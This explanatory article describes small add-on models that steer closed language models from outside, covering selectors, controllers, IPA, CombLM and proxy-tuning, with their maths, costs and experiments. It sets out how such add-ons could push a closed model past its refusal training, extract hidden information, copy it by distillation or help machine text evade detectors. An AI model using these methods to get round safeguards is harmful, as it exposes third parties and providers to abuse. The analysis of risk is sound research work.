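# Add-on models that steer or extract from closed AI models: misuse risk and proposed responses

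## What add-on models are and why their makers warn of misuse

An add-on model is a separate, usually small model that changes a large language model's output without altering the large model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Developers build add-ons mainly for closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. The provider of a closed model, the company that runs it and sets its terms of use, keeps the weights private. Everyone else uses the model through a service, usually an API, which lets a customer's program send text and receive the model's output. Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.

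Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and their partners have built two add-ons. *BBOX-ADAPTER* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is a selector, a small model that scores several outputs of the closed model and keeps the best. *Matryoshka* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is a controller, which writes guidance and sends it to the closed model together with the user's request. Both tools make a closed model better at harmless work such as school mathematics. Both groups also warned, briefly and outside their main argument, that the same component could push a closed model into toxic output, and Li and colleagues added that it could draw sensitive information out of one. How much weight those warnings deserve depends on the marginal risk, which is the harm the component makes possible beyond what a misuser could do without it.

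### How a language model chooses its words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the scores into token probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, then its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 therefore stand at odds of about 2.7 to 1, and adding 1 to the lower score makes them equally likely. The service then draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats the step. Since the draw is usually random to some degree, the same question can bring different answers on different tries.

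Learning to predict text does not by itself teach a model to refuse requests. Providers therefore add refusal training, a later stage that makes the model likely to refuse harmful requests. This changes the probabilities of the model's responses but does not necessarily remove what it learned earlier. Most providers also filter the model's inputs and outputs and check customers' accounts. Together, these measures are a provider's safeguards.

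### Why customers want to change a closed model

Plain instructions can achieve a lot, and Google Cloud advises its customers to start with them. They work less well for behaviour that is easier to show than to describe. Google Cloud's examples include a classifier that should answer with only a single phrase, a chatbot that must keep up a persona, and a chat summary that replaces the speakers' names with numbered labels. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* lists specialised business knowledge, consistency and speed as selling points of fine-tuning.

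The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the wanted behaviour (a hundred or more, according to Google Cloud). Anyone with the hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model, but only the provider can fine-tune a closed one, so customers depend on the provider selling fine-tuning as a service.

Fine-tuning is unavailable to new OpenAI customers and for nearly all Claude models, but Google still offers it for Gemini. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and on July 2 to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers lose the ability to start new training jobs on January 6, 2027. Fine-tuning was never widely available for Anthropic's models. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock as the only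 fully managed service that offered it for Claude. As of June 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed only one Claude model, the small Claude 3 Haiku. Google tunes Gemini on customers' data using demonstrations, preferences and reinforcement learning (trial and error against a score).

Even when customers can buy fine-tuning, it may cost too much. Sun and colleagues adapted OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo to StrategyQA, a set of questions that leave the necessary reasoning steps unstated. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, used through Microsoft's cloud, cost $153, while training the selector cost $3.48. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fine-tuning cost $216.50 and training the selector cost $11.58. Running costs differed much less. Answering a thousand StrategyQA questions cost $7.50 with the fine-tuned model, $5.37 with the selector and $0.41 with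 neither. The selector adds to the running cost because the closed model writes many candidate passages and the customer pays for all of them. Fine-tuning was more accurate than the selector on StrategyQA but not on GSM8K. These prices are old, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed October 23, 2026 as the model's shutdown date.

A customer who uses a tuning service uploads the training examples, which Sun and colleagues say may not be possible with data such as electronic health records. Google Cloud stores both the converted dataset and the tuned model in a region that the customer picks. An add-on lets the customer keep the labelled examples on its own systems, but the arrangement still isn't private, because each question goes to the provider in both training and use. Li and colleagues concede this for personalised services, where the request or the user history sent with it may contain sensitive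 information.

Finally, Sun and colleagues complain that tuning services are opaque, because customers can set a few options, such as the number of passes over the data, but often can't find out which parts of the model the provider trained.

### Three levels of access

What an outsider can do to a model depends on how much of it they can see, and Sun and colleagues sort adaptation methods by this level of access. With white-box access, the user can read and change the weights, as with any open-weight model. With grey-box access, the user sees token probabilities but not the weights. With black-box access, the user sees only the finished text. A provider's tuning service doesn't fit neatly into one category, because the provider uses white-box access to tune the model for a customer who still sees only what the API returns.

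The line between grey-box and black-box models is not sharp. OpenAI documents a setting, logprobs, that returns the log probability of each token in the answer, which is more than a strict black box would give. Sun and colleagues nevertheless classed the GPT models after GPT-3 as black-box, because the API gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each position, and because in October 2023 OpenAI had withdrawn an older function that let users look up the probabilities of a whole text. Several grey-box methods need the full distribution over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, and five probabilities are too few to reconstruct it.

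Access seems to have narrowed unevenly since then, though the evidence is a handful of developers' posts, which can be wrong or out of date within weeks. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer gives the error message to expect from GPT-5 models: reasoning models (those that write out intermediate steps before they answer) do not support log probabilities. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer gets them with reasoning switched off, but loses them again when requesting output in a fixed format. A third developer, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, gets them from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from the newer 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. A method that needs grey-box access may therefore work on one model and fail on its successor.

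Authors also use the labels differently. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) calls a method "black-box" that learns one fixed list of corrections to token scores and submits it through a setting that many APIs offer. The method does not access the weights, but it uses token probabilities to calculate the corrections, which would make it grey-box in the scheme of Sun and colleagues.

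### Outside the model or inside it

The word "adapter" causes confusion here because in most technical writing it means a weight adapter, a small set of extra weights loaded into a model. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves a large table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables, B and A, so that the layer computes (W + BA)x instead of Wx. Training changes only B and A, so the adapter is small enough to share on a model hub, a website where developers publish and download models and adapters. Loading an adapter requires either the model's weights or a host that holds them and agrees to load it. Google Cloud, for example, trains such an adapter on its own machines when a customer tunes Gemini by reinforcement learning.

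The selector in *BBOX-ADAPTER* is a separate model with 0.1 to 0.3 billion parameters (another word for weights). It runs on the customer's computer and reads what the closed model has written, so despite its name, it is not an adapter inside the closed model. Li and colleagues' controller, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, also runs outside the closed model. They trained it with LoRA, but they applied LoRA to Llama, whose weights anyone can get, and not to the closed model. The survey *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes methods that store the task in weights, which require access to the model's parameters, from methods that work through prompts, which need only its ordinary input and output.

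| Component | Where it runs | Access it needs to the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Add-on that changes token probabilities | Outside | Grey-box: token probabilities, or a setting that adjusts token scores |
| Selector, as in Sun and colleagues | Outside | Black-box: several finished outputs to choose from |
| Controller, as in Li and colleagues | Outside | Black-box: finished text, in reply to guidance sent with the request |
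| Weight adapter (LoRA), for comparison | Inside | White-box, or a host that loads it |

For misuse the difference matters in two ways. A provider that trains and hosts a weight adapter has the training data and the adapter in its hands and can inspect both. Of an add-on it sees only the traffic: requests that arrive and answers that leave. An add-on can also outlive the model it was made for. OpenAI retires fine-tuned models along with the base models under them, whereas Sun and colleagues took a selector trained on gpt-3.5-turbo, attached it unchanged to two other models and raised their average scores by 6.85 and 4.50 percentage points. (Nearly all of that came from two of the three tests. On school mathematics the gain was under a fifth of a point.)

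Researchers have continued to use this design since 2024. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) uses a small local model to steer a large remote one through a commercial API, this time for image recognition, and compares this setup to AI agent systems in which a cheap adviser model plans and a large model executes.

### What the makers warned of

Sun and colleagues train their selector on positive examples from what they call the target domain, the sort of output they want, and negative examples from the closed model's usual output. In their experiments, the target was good answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Their impact statement, which covers the work's social effects, names a "non-negligible risk" that somebody might define a harmful target domain, gather toxic text to represent it and train a selector towards that. Closed models tend not to write such text, they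 say, but the add-on might get one to do so. They say an attacker could also exploit information from inside the add-on, which its owner can read in full. They hope to reduce these risks in later work.

In an appendix on limitations, under the heading "Malign Usage", Li and colleagues warn that malicious users could use the controller for harmful purposes and manipulate a closed model into output that it would otherwise resist. Unlike the earlier paper, they also warn that the guidance the controller writes might be used to extract sensitive information from the closed model, though they don't say what information, or whose. Elsewhere in the appendix, they list misinformation and hate speech as possible results. They also note that training a controller means storing records of its exchanges with the closed model, which someone could mishandle.

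These passages are warnings, and neither group trained a harmful selector or controller or tried to extract anything. Sun and colleagues tested their selector on four sets of questions. Li and colleagues tested their controller on personalised tasks (such as writing headlines in a given journalist's style), mathematics, and errands in a simulated household. The papers therefore don't report how often misuse succeeds or compare it with other ways of getting the same text. The two warnings are also not independent, because four of the five people who wrote *BBOX-ADAPTER* also co-wrote *Matryoshka*, and the later warning follows the earlier one closely, in places even in its wording.

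The designs themselves do support the worry, because the training procedure works for any target the user supplies, including a harmful one. This does not mean the closed model will produce harmful output, since a selector can keep only what the closed model has already written, and a controller's guidance is subject to the same safeguards as any other input.

### Three outcomes under one word

"Misuse" in these discussions covers at least three different results, with different victims and different tests of success.

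Producing barred content means getting a closed model to write text that its provider has trained it to refuse, such as hate speech or instructions for causing injury. The people harmed are mostly third parties. The added risk depends heavily on what other sources offer, because a misuser who can get equivalent text from an open-weight model or a library gains little by steering a closed one.

Revealing hidden information means getting a model to disclose something that its provider, or a business that builds on it, meant to keep private. This could be a passage memorised from the training data, the instructions that a business places before its customers' messages, or facts about how the model is built. The disclosure may harm the company or a person whose details were in the data. An attacker cannot use an open-weight model instead, because the secret is specific to the targeted model.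 Success is also harder to judge, because language models can invent plausible text, such as a false address, that looks real until somebody checks it.

Copying behaviour means recording a closed model's outputs and training another model to reproduce them, a process called distillation. Neither of the two warnings mentions it. Distillation has many legitimate uses. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a service in which a small "student" learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Distillation without the consent of the teacher's provider directly harms that provider by exploiting its investment, and may also harm other people if the copy gains the teacher's abilities without its refusals. Training for Li and colleagues' controller also began with a small amount of distillation. They had stronger models such as GPT-4 write sample guidance,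 and trained the controller to imitate it before the main training started. A provider looking at any one of those requests would have had little evidence of whether the answer would be used to train an add-on or a rival model.

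## Add-ons that change the closed model's word probabilities

An add-on controls a closed model most finely when it can change each token's probability before the token is drawn. The user's program requests the closed model's token probabilities from the service, combines them with those of a small model on the user's own computer, and draws each token from the combined probabilities. This requires grey-box access and a service that will continue a partly written answer. In *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)*, Lu, Brahman and colleagues (2023) developed a way to train such a small model towards almost any goal, and they warned about misuse a year before Sun and colleagues did.

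### Multiplying two sets of odds

IPA combines the two models by multiplication. If p_closed(y) is the probability that the closed model gives to token y after the text so far, and p_adapter(y) is the small model's probability for the same token, then

p_combined(y) = p_closed(y) × p_adapter(y) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the products over the whole vocabulary, so that the combined probabilities add up to 1. (The adapter here, like the one in *BBOX-ADAPTER*, is a separate model.)

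Suppose an office wants its minutes in a formal style. The closed model has written "The meeting will" and, for simplicity, can choose among only three next words: "start" (probability 0.6), "begin" (0.3) and "commence" (0.1). An adapter trained on formal prose gives the same words 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.06, 0.09 and 0.06, and dividing each product by their sum gives about 0.29, 0.43 and 0.29. The probability of "commence" nearly triples, but the most likely word is now "begin", which both models gave 0.3.

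Suppose the closed model starts from probabilities of 0.699, 0.300 and 0.001, the last for "commence". The same adapter raises that word only to about 0.004. Because the method multiplies the two models' probabilities, a very low probability from the closed model can keep a word unlikely even when the adapter favors it.

The closed model's veto weakens as the adapter's preferences get stronger. An adapter that gave "commence" a probability of 0.999 and split the rest evenly would raise the word's combined probability to about two in three, even if the closed model gave it only 0.001. But the adapter would have to be that lopsided wherever the closed model gave the wanted word a very low probability, and at those points the adapter, a small model, would be choosing the words almost alone.

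### Training only the small model

The adapter learns its probabilities by reinforcement learning. The combined model writes practice texts, a scoring function called the reward rates them, and the training algorithm adjusts the adapter's weights so that highly rated text becomes more likely. The large model's weights stay frozen. Lu and colleagues tried three reinforcement learning algorithms on the same task with GPT-2 as the large model, and the results hardly differed, so the method doesn't depend on a particular algorithm.

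Training the adapter takes many practice texts, and running a model the size of GPT-3 for every token costs too much. Lu and colleagues therefore train the adapter alongside a smaller stand-in, which they call the approximate policy, then attach the finished adapter to the real model. The stand-in can be an existing smaller model if it writes similarly enough. For GPT-3 they used a version of GPT-2, whose weights are public. Where GPT-2 couldn't do the task at all, they first distilled GPT-3 into it.

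The choice of stand-in affects how easily a provider can notice misuse. If the stand-in is an existing public model, the add-on can be trained without a single request to the closed model, and the provider first sees its effects when somebody uses it. Distilling a stand-in requires answers from the closed model, which leaves a small trace. For a task in which GPT-3 had to fit given keywords into a sentence in a fixed order, those answers cost $28.59, compared with $156.82 for fine-tuning GPT-3 itself. The comparison excludes computing, and training for the whole paper took about 3,000 GPU hours. The adapter raised the share of correct sentences on that task from 37% to 89%, slightly above GPT-4's 85%.

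### The toxicity experiment

Lu and colleagues' main test was a safety task. They took prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence openings designed to elicit toxic text from language models, and generated 25 continuations for each. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, rated every continuation. The "toxicity probability" is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was rated toxic. The large model was text-davinci-003, from the GPT-3 family, and the adapter was the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

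| Set-up | Toxicity probability | Perplexity (lower means more predictable text) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 alone | 0.197 | 10.65 |
| GPT-3 with five examples in the prompt | 0.132 | 15.96 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on non-toxic text | 0.176 | 20.19 |
| GPT-3 with an adapter trained on GPT-2 | 0.056 | 10.34 |
| GPT-3 with an adapter trained on a distilled GPT-3 | 0.028 | 12.68 |

An adapter trained without GPT-3 cut GPT-3's toxicity probability by more than two thirds, with no loss of fluency on this measure. Training on the distilled copy halved the remaining probability, with some loss of fluency. Both adapters did much better than fine-tuning GPT-3 on clean text, perhaps because reinforcement learning optimizes the score directly, while fine-tuning only trains the model on examples.

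Perspective API's scores should be discounted a little because it both rewarded the adapter in training and graded it afterwards. The adapter may have learned partly to produce text that scores better without being less toxic. Lu and colleagues also asked people to compare outputs on 100 of the prompts. The raters found the second adapter's text less toxic than plain GPT-3's in 18% of comparisons and more toxic in 5%. For the adapter trained on GPT-2, the figures were 17% and 9%. These ratings also favor the adapters, but in most comparisons neither text was rated less toxic, so the effect is smaller than Perspective API's scores suggest.

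Their other tasks show that the training follows the reward literally. When they rewarded a chatbot for safety alone, it started giving bland replies such as "I don't know", and they had to add coherence and engagement to the reward to make it conversational again. When they rewarded another chatbot only for being faithful to a source text, it often copied that text.

### Averages and differences

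Multiplication is one of several ways to combine two models, and the closed model's near-veto depends on which one the user picks. Ormazabal, Artetxe and Agirre (2023), in *CombLM*, mostly use a weighted average:

p_combined(y) = λ p_small(y) + (1 − λ) p_large(y).

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. It can be a constant, or a tiny neural network can set it for each token. The version that worked best overall uses only how spread out each model's probabilities are, a rough measure of the model's confidence. Training that network requires the large model's predictions on a small set of texts, but not access to its weights. A hundred passages worked almost as well as a thousand.

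Ormazabal and colleagues treated OPT-30B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, as if it were closed and paired it with a 1.3-billion-parameter model from the same family, fine-tuned on the kind of text they wanted. On Amazon reviews, the pair had a perplexity of 15.50 (lower is better), against 17.00 for the small model alone and 20.37 for the large one. The pair's perplexity was 9% lower than the better single model's on the reviews, 4% lower on court opinions and 2% lower on Enron emails. When the small model was not fine-tuned, the combination was no better than OPT-30B alone.

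Averaging the two models' probabilities prevents the large model from ruling out a word that the small model favors. With equal weights, "commence" keeps a probability of at least 0.3, half of the small model's 0.6, even if the large model gives it almost none. The drawback is that, in that case, nearly all of the word's probability comes from the small model.

Proxy-tuning, from Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, uses two small models, one tuned for the wanted behaviour and the same one before tuning. The program takes the difference between their logits and adds it to the large model's:

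s_combined = s_large + α (s_tuned − s_untuned).

The number α sets the strength of the steering and is 1 in most of the experiments. Because logits are on a logarithmic scale, adding them multiplies the probabilities, so p_combined is proportional to p_large × (p_tuned / p_untuned)^α. The large model's probability for a word is therefore multiplied by a factor that reflects how much tuning changed the small model's probability for that word, whereas IPA multiplies it by the small model's probability itself.

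The difference shows up with rare words. Suppose tuning changes the small model's probabilities for "start", "begin" and "commence" from 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01 to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. "Commence" is now sixty times as likely, so the add-on multiplies the large model's probability for "commence" by sixty before rescaling all the probabilities.

| Rule for combining the models | "start" | "begin" | "commence" |
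|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 70% | 30% | 0.1% |
| Product, as in IPA | 44% | 56% | 0.4% |
| Equal average, the simplest rule in CombLM | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Proxy-tuning with α = 1 | 29% | 57% | 15% |

(The percentages are rounded.) A larger α would push "commence" higher still.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on school mathematics problems whose solutions all end with four hash signs and the answer. The large untuned Llama 2 models would not be expected to use this ending, but under proxy-tuning they used it in more than 99.7% of their solutions. The large models' own abilities also contributed to the results. The steered 70-billion-parameter model solved 54% of the problems, compared with 41% for the small tuned model alone and 10% for the untuned 70-billion-parameter model.

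Proxy-tuning can also transfer a whole style of behaviour. Llama 2 comes in a plain version and a "chat" version, which Meta trained to follow instructions and converse safely. Adding the difference between the two 7-billion-parameter versions' token scores to those of the plain 70-billion-parameter model closed 88% of the gap to Meta's own chat model of that size, averaged over five measures. The share of toxic answers on ToxiGen, a test built from hateful statements that the model should decline to continue, fell from 67% to zero. Many of the words whose scores rose most belonged to phrases such as "I cannot provide" and "is a common myth". Much of what safety training does to a model therefore appears as a shift in token scores, which a much smaller model can supply from outside.

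All three methods require the add-on and the closed model to cut text into the same tokens, because otherwise the program can't match their lists. Liu and colleagues point out that OpenAI publishes its tokenisers (the programs that do the cutting) even for closed models such as GPT-4. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) eased the requirement by converting each model's predictions into predictions about single bytes, the units in which computers store characters. A user therefore no longer needs a small model from the same family as the one being steered. With this method, a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models steered Llama 3.1 8B, which comes from a different developer, and the steered model consistently beat both the plain Llama and the small tuned model.

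### A reward can point either way

IPA is dual-use because its training procedure takes a reward as input and works the same way whatever that reward measures. The same procedure made text less toxic, put keywords in order and kept a chatbot to its sources. If it can lower a property that a scorer can measure, it should also be able to raise that property when the reward favours it. Lu and colleagues advertise the method as serving an "arbitrary user objective", and they acknowledge in their closing section that someone could use it to make models produce hateful or toxic content or misinformation. CombLM and proxy-tuning are dual-use for the same reason, except that the user chooses the text used to tune the small model instead of a reward.

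One of Lu and colleagues' experiments would suit someone who wanted to pass off machine-written text as human, without needing to be reversed. To get more natural news prose, they included in the reward a detector's estimate that a human had written the text, and the detector's rating of GPT-3's output rose from about 19 to 33 out of 100.

Still, an adapter's success at lowering toxicity is weaker evidence than it seems that one could raise it, partly because of the near-veto. Plain GPT-3 produced no toxic continuation for about 80% of prompts designed to provoke one. An adapter that lowers toxicity therefore reinforces a tendency the large model already has, whereas one that raised it would work against that tendency and against any refusal training the provider had added. The arithmetic allows this, as the table shows for "commence", and the hash signs show that it can work on real models.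 But producing hash signs did not require overcoming refusal training, because the model had none. None of these papers trained an add-on to push a model towards output that its developer had trained it to refuse, so they don't show how strong the steering would have to be or how good the resulting text would be.

There are hints that strong steering makes the large model less useful. When Liu and colleagues increased the steering strength, α, on a set of misleading questions, the answers became steadily more truthful, but they were most informative at 0.4 and less so beyond that, because the model declined to answer more often. When they steered the large Llama 2 models with a small model specialised in programming, the result was usually no better than the small model alone. This would be a drawback for a misuser, who steers a closed model to use abilities that the small one lacks and gets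 less benefit from them the more the add-on has to overrule the large model.

Lu and colleagues "foresee minimal risk introduced by IPA specifically" because malicious users can already exploit existing techniques, but they offer no measurement of the added risk. A limitation they list is a better reason for calm. IPA needs the large model's logits, and GPT-4, the strongest model they mention, didn't provide them.

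### Which services still return probabilities

How much this limitation matters depends on what providers return and in what form. IPA, CombLM and proxy-tuning are grey-box methods that need the full probability distribution, but commercial APIs return at most a short list of probabilities.

Liu and colleagues tried proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5, whose API returned only the five likeliest tokens. The API also refused to continue a half-written answer, which ruled out anything longer than one token. They therefore used multiple-choice questions about recent news, where the program only has to reweigh A, B, C and D. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, a statistically significant gain, but its small size shows how much the interface limited the method. With full probabilities, the closed model can nearly rule out a token by giving it a very low probability. A short list completely rules out every token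 not on it, because the program has no figure to multiply for them. If refusal training has pushed a word out of the top five or twenty, reweighing the list won't bring it back.

Liu and colleagues ended their paper by asking developers to share output probabilities so that people could use methods like theirs. The big providers have mostly restricted access to these probabilities for their leading models.

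OpenAI's strongest models of autumn 2026 don't return log probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* entry for September 3 says that GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, does not support them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says developers must remove requests for log probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no such setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so the guide implies that these models can still return log probabilities when they answer without reasoning first. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, and their changelog entry doesn't mention log probabilities.

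The best evidence on how OpenAI returns word probabilities comes from developers' own tests on older models. In the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a developer posts a working request for the 20 most likely tokens at each position from GPT-4.1 nano. Results with the GPT-5 series were less consistent. One participant in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tried four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and three returned a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. Another got the probability of the chosen token from the GPT-5.4 series, but with an empty list of alternatives. That probability may help a developer judge how confident the model was, but an add-on needs alternatives to reweigh. The same participant later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, though not from its smaller version. One user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* claims, without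 proof, that OpenAI calculates the probabilities it returns separately and hides some tokens from them. If this is right, even the short lists do not exactly match the probabilities the model used.

Google offered probabilities for a while and then withdrew them from its newer models. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for the chosen token and its top alternatives in Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for developers. By early 2026, developers were reporting that requests which had worked the day before now failed on the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*). One developer also lost access on Gemini 2.5, but that may have been temporary, since the feature later worked on 2.5 Flash. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer asked whether the change was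 a fault or a decision. Someone who appears to be on Google's staff replied that the service is working as intended and no longer returns log probabilities for the 3.X models.

Indirect evidence suggests that Claude's API does not return log probabilities. Anthropic runs a compatibility layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's API call Claude, and Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* lists the field for log probabilities as "always empty". The Chinese edition, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, still did so in June 2026. Both pages describe the compatibility layer rather than Anthropic's own interface, but it would be odd to leave the field empty if Claude's API returned log probabilities.

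None of these pages gives a reason for the withdrawals. They may be unrelated to misuse of add-ons, since token probabilities also reveal things about a model that its provider may want to keep private. A user can't run IPA, CombLM or proxy-tuning as published on GPT-6 Astra or the Gemini 3 models, and probably can't on Claude. The methods still work in full on open-weight models, where the user could retrain the weights directly, and a limited version may work on the smaller OpenAI models that still return a short list of token probabilities. An add-on that steers the leading closed models has to work with only their finished text.

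## Add-ons that choose among the closed model's answers

A selector needs only the closed model's text output, so it still works on models that no longer return token probabilities. Sun and colleagues apply theirs sentence by sentence as the model generates the answer.

### Scoring passages instead of words

If x is the question, y a possible answer and g(x, y) the selector's score for that answer, then the adapted model gives the answer a probability of

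p_adapted(y | x) = p_closed(y | x) × exp(g(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the products over all possible answers. Suppose a closed model answers a mathematics problem correctly 20% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 80%. If the selector scores the right answer 2 and the wrong one 0, their weights are 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the right answer's probability rises to about 65%. If the closed model never gave the right answer, its weight would be zero whatever the score.

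IPA does the same multiplication for single tokens. For whole answers, nobody can do it directly, because the service doesn't reveal p_closed and no computer could sum over every possible text. Sun and colleagues instead sample candidate answers from the closed model. It produces likely answers more often than unlikely ones, so the mix of candidates reflects its probabilities. The program then keeps the highest-scoring candidate, which is cruder than applying the formula. In the example, it would return the right answer whenever that answer was among the candidates.

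For longer answers, the program uses a beam search, which builds the answer in stages. The closed model writes several versions of the first sentence, and the program keeps the three that the selector scores highest as its beams. The closed model then continues each beam in several ways, the selector scores each continuation together with the text before it, and the program again keeps the top three. This repeats until all three texts have ended or the program reaches a set number of steps, and the highest-scoring text becomes the answer.

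Sun and colleagues illustrate the search with a GSM8K problem about two planes. One makes 44 trips a day, half as many as the other. The busier plane makes three quarters of its trips to Greece and splits the rest equally between France and Germany. On its own, gpt-3.5-turbo settled on one flight to France before calculating that the busier plane makes 88 trips. The search kept a first sentence that calculated the 88 trips, and the model then reached the correct answer of 11 flights to France.

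### Learning to rank

The selector trains on groups of answers to the same question, each containing one positive example and several negative ones. A ranking loss rewards the selector for scoring the positive example above the negatives. Only the differences between scores affect this loss, so the selector doesn't have to learn an absolute scale. A second term in the training objective penalises very large scores, which would make training unstable.

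With perfect training, exp(g) would be proportional to p_target / p_closed, which is how many times more common a text is in the target domain than in the closed model's output. The formula multiplies p_closed by exp(g) because multiplying p_closed by this ratio gives p_target.

The choice of training loss strongly affects accuracy. Sun and colleagues also trained a selector to predict hidden words in good answers, then used its predictions as scores. With that selector, accuracy on StrategyQA was at most 61.5%, below the closed model's unaided 66.6%. Accuracy was 71.6% with a selector trained on the ranking loss.

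Training runs in rounds, because a selector that has learned to reject crude mistakes needs subtler ones to learn from:

1. The closed model and the current selector together produce new answers to the training questions.
2. Reference solutions, human raters or a stronger model (GPT-4 in the experiments) determine which answers are good. A new answer can replace an older positive example, and the rejected ones become negatives.
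3. The training algorithm updates the selector, and the next round begins.

An untrained selector made gpt-3.5-turbo worse on StrategyQA. After one round of training, the model did better with the selector than alone, and results kept improving in later rounds.

### Results on gpt-3.5-turbo

The main results are for a model from 2023 and are now dated. Scores are accuracy in percent, except on TruthfulQA, where they are the percentage of answers that were both true and informative. TruthfulQA is a set of questions likely to draw popular falsehoods as answers, and ScienceQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

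| Set-up | StrategyQA | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo alone | 66.59 | 67.51 | 77.00 | 72.90 |
| With selector, trained on reference solutions | 71.62 | 73.86 | 79.70 | 78.53 |
| With selector, trained on GPT-4's choices | 69.85 | 73.50 | 82.10 | 78.30 |
| With selector, trained on both | 72.27 | 74.28 | 83.60 | 79.40 |
| Provider's fine-tuning | 76.86 | 69.94 | 95.00 | 79.00 |

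The largest gain was 6.77 points, on GSM8K. Training the selector on GPT-4's choices worked nearly as well as training it on reference solutions, and better on TruthfulQA, so a user doesn't need correct answers to train one. On StrategyQA, fine-tuning beat the selector by about five points but cost 44 times as much.

Some of these differences are less certain than they look. The StrategyQA test had 229 questions, so a five-point gain means about a dozen more correct answers, and the TruthfulQA test had only 100 questions. Sun and colleagues also report the better of two selector sizes throughout. The selector's win over fine-tuning on GSM8K is tentative too, because they could afford only three fine-tuning runs, at about $200 each. The table shows the best run. The worst scored 66.71%, below the untuned model.

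A simpler version without search, in which the closed model writes complete answers and the selector picks one, achieved more than half of the gain on StrategyQA and GSM8K. On StrategyQA, it reached 69.87% for $2.20 per thousand questions, compared with $5.37 for the full search. On GSM8K, it reached 71.13% for $3.10, compared with 74.28% for $12.46 with the full search. These running costs include the API's token charges but not the computer that runs the selector.

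### Moving the selector to another model

When Sun and colleagues moved their selectors to two other models, the gains were much larger on StrategyQA than on GSM8K. OpenAI's older davinci-002 gained 15.42 points on StrategyQA and 0.12 on GSM8K. Mixtral-8×7B, an open-weight model that they treated as closed, gained 4.06 and 0.15 points, respectively.

The large gain for davinci-002 may come mostly from the selector choosing complete answers, rather than better-reasoned ones. StrategyQA's questions have yes-or-no answers, and davinci-002 alone got only 44.19% right, which is worse than guessing, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer.

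A likely reason for the lack of improvement on GSM8K is that the selector had learned to spot gpt-3.5-turbo's mistakes and didn't recognise Mixtral's. A shortage of correct answers is a less likely reason. Mixtral solved 47% of the problems in a single try, so its candidates must often have included a correct solution.

For an open-weight model, training the weights works better than adding a selector. A selector trained for Mixtral itself raised its StrategyQA score from 59.91% to 66.08%, but a LoRA adapter with about the same number of parameters raised it to 73.80%.

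### What selection can find

A selector helps only if the closed model produces a good answer and the selector recognises it. If each of k samples is independently correct with probability q, the probability that at least one is correct is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

| Chance that one sample is correct | 15 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 14% | 63% | nearly 100% |
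| 0.1% | 1.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the model answers a hard question correctly 1% of the time, 15 samples will contain a correct answer about 14% of the time. In the last row, neither more samples nor a better selector helps. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) states this limit for selectors in general and adds that a badly aligned selector may favour wrong answers even when a right one is available.

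The user's chance of getting a correct answer can be far below 14% if the selector makes mistakes. Suppose it ranks a correct answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time. If only one of the 15 answers is correct, that answer has to beat 14 wrong ones. If those comparisons were independent, it would win 0.9^14, or 23%, of the time. The user would then get a correct answer to about 3% of such questions, which is three times the original rate but still far below 14%.

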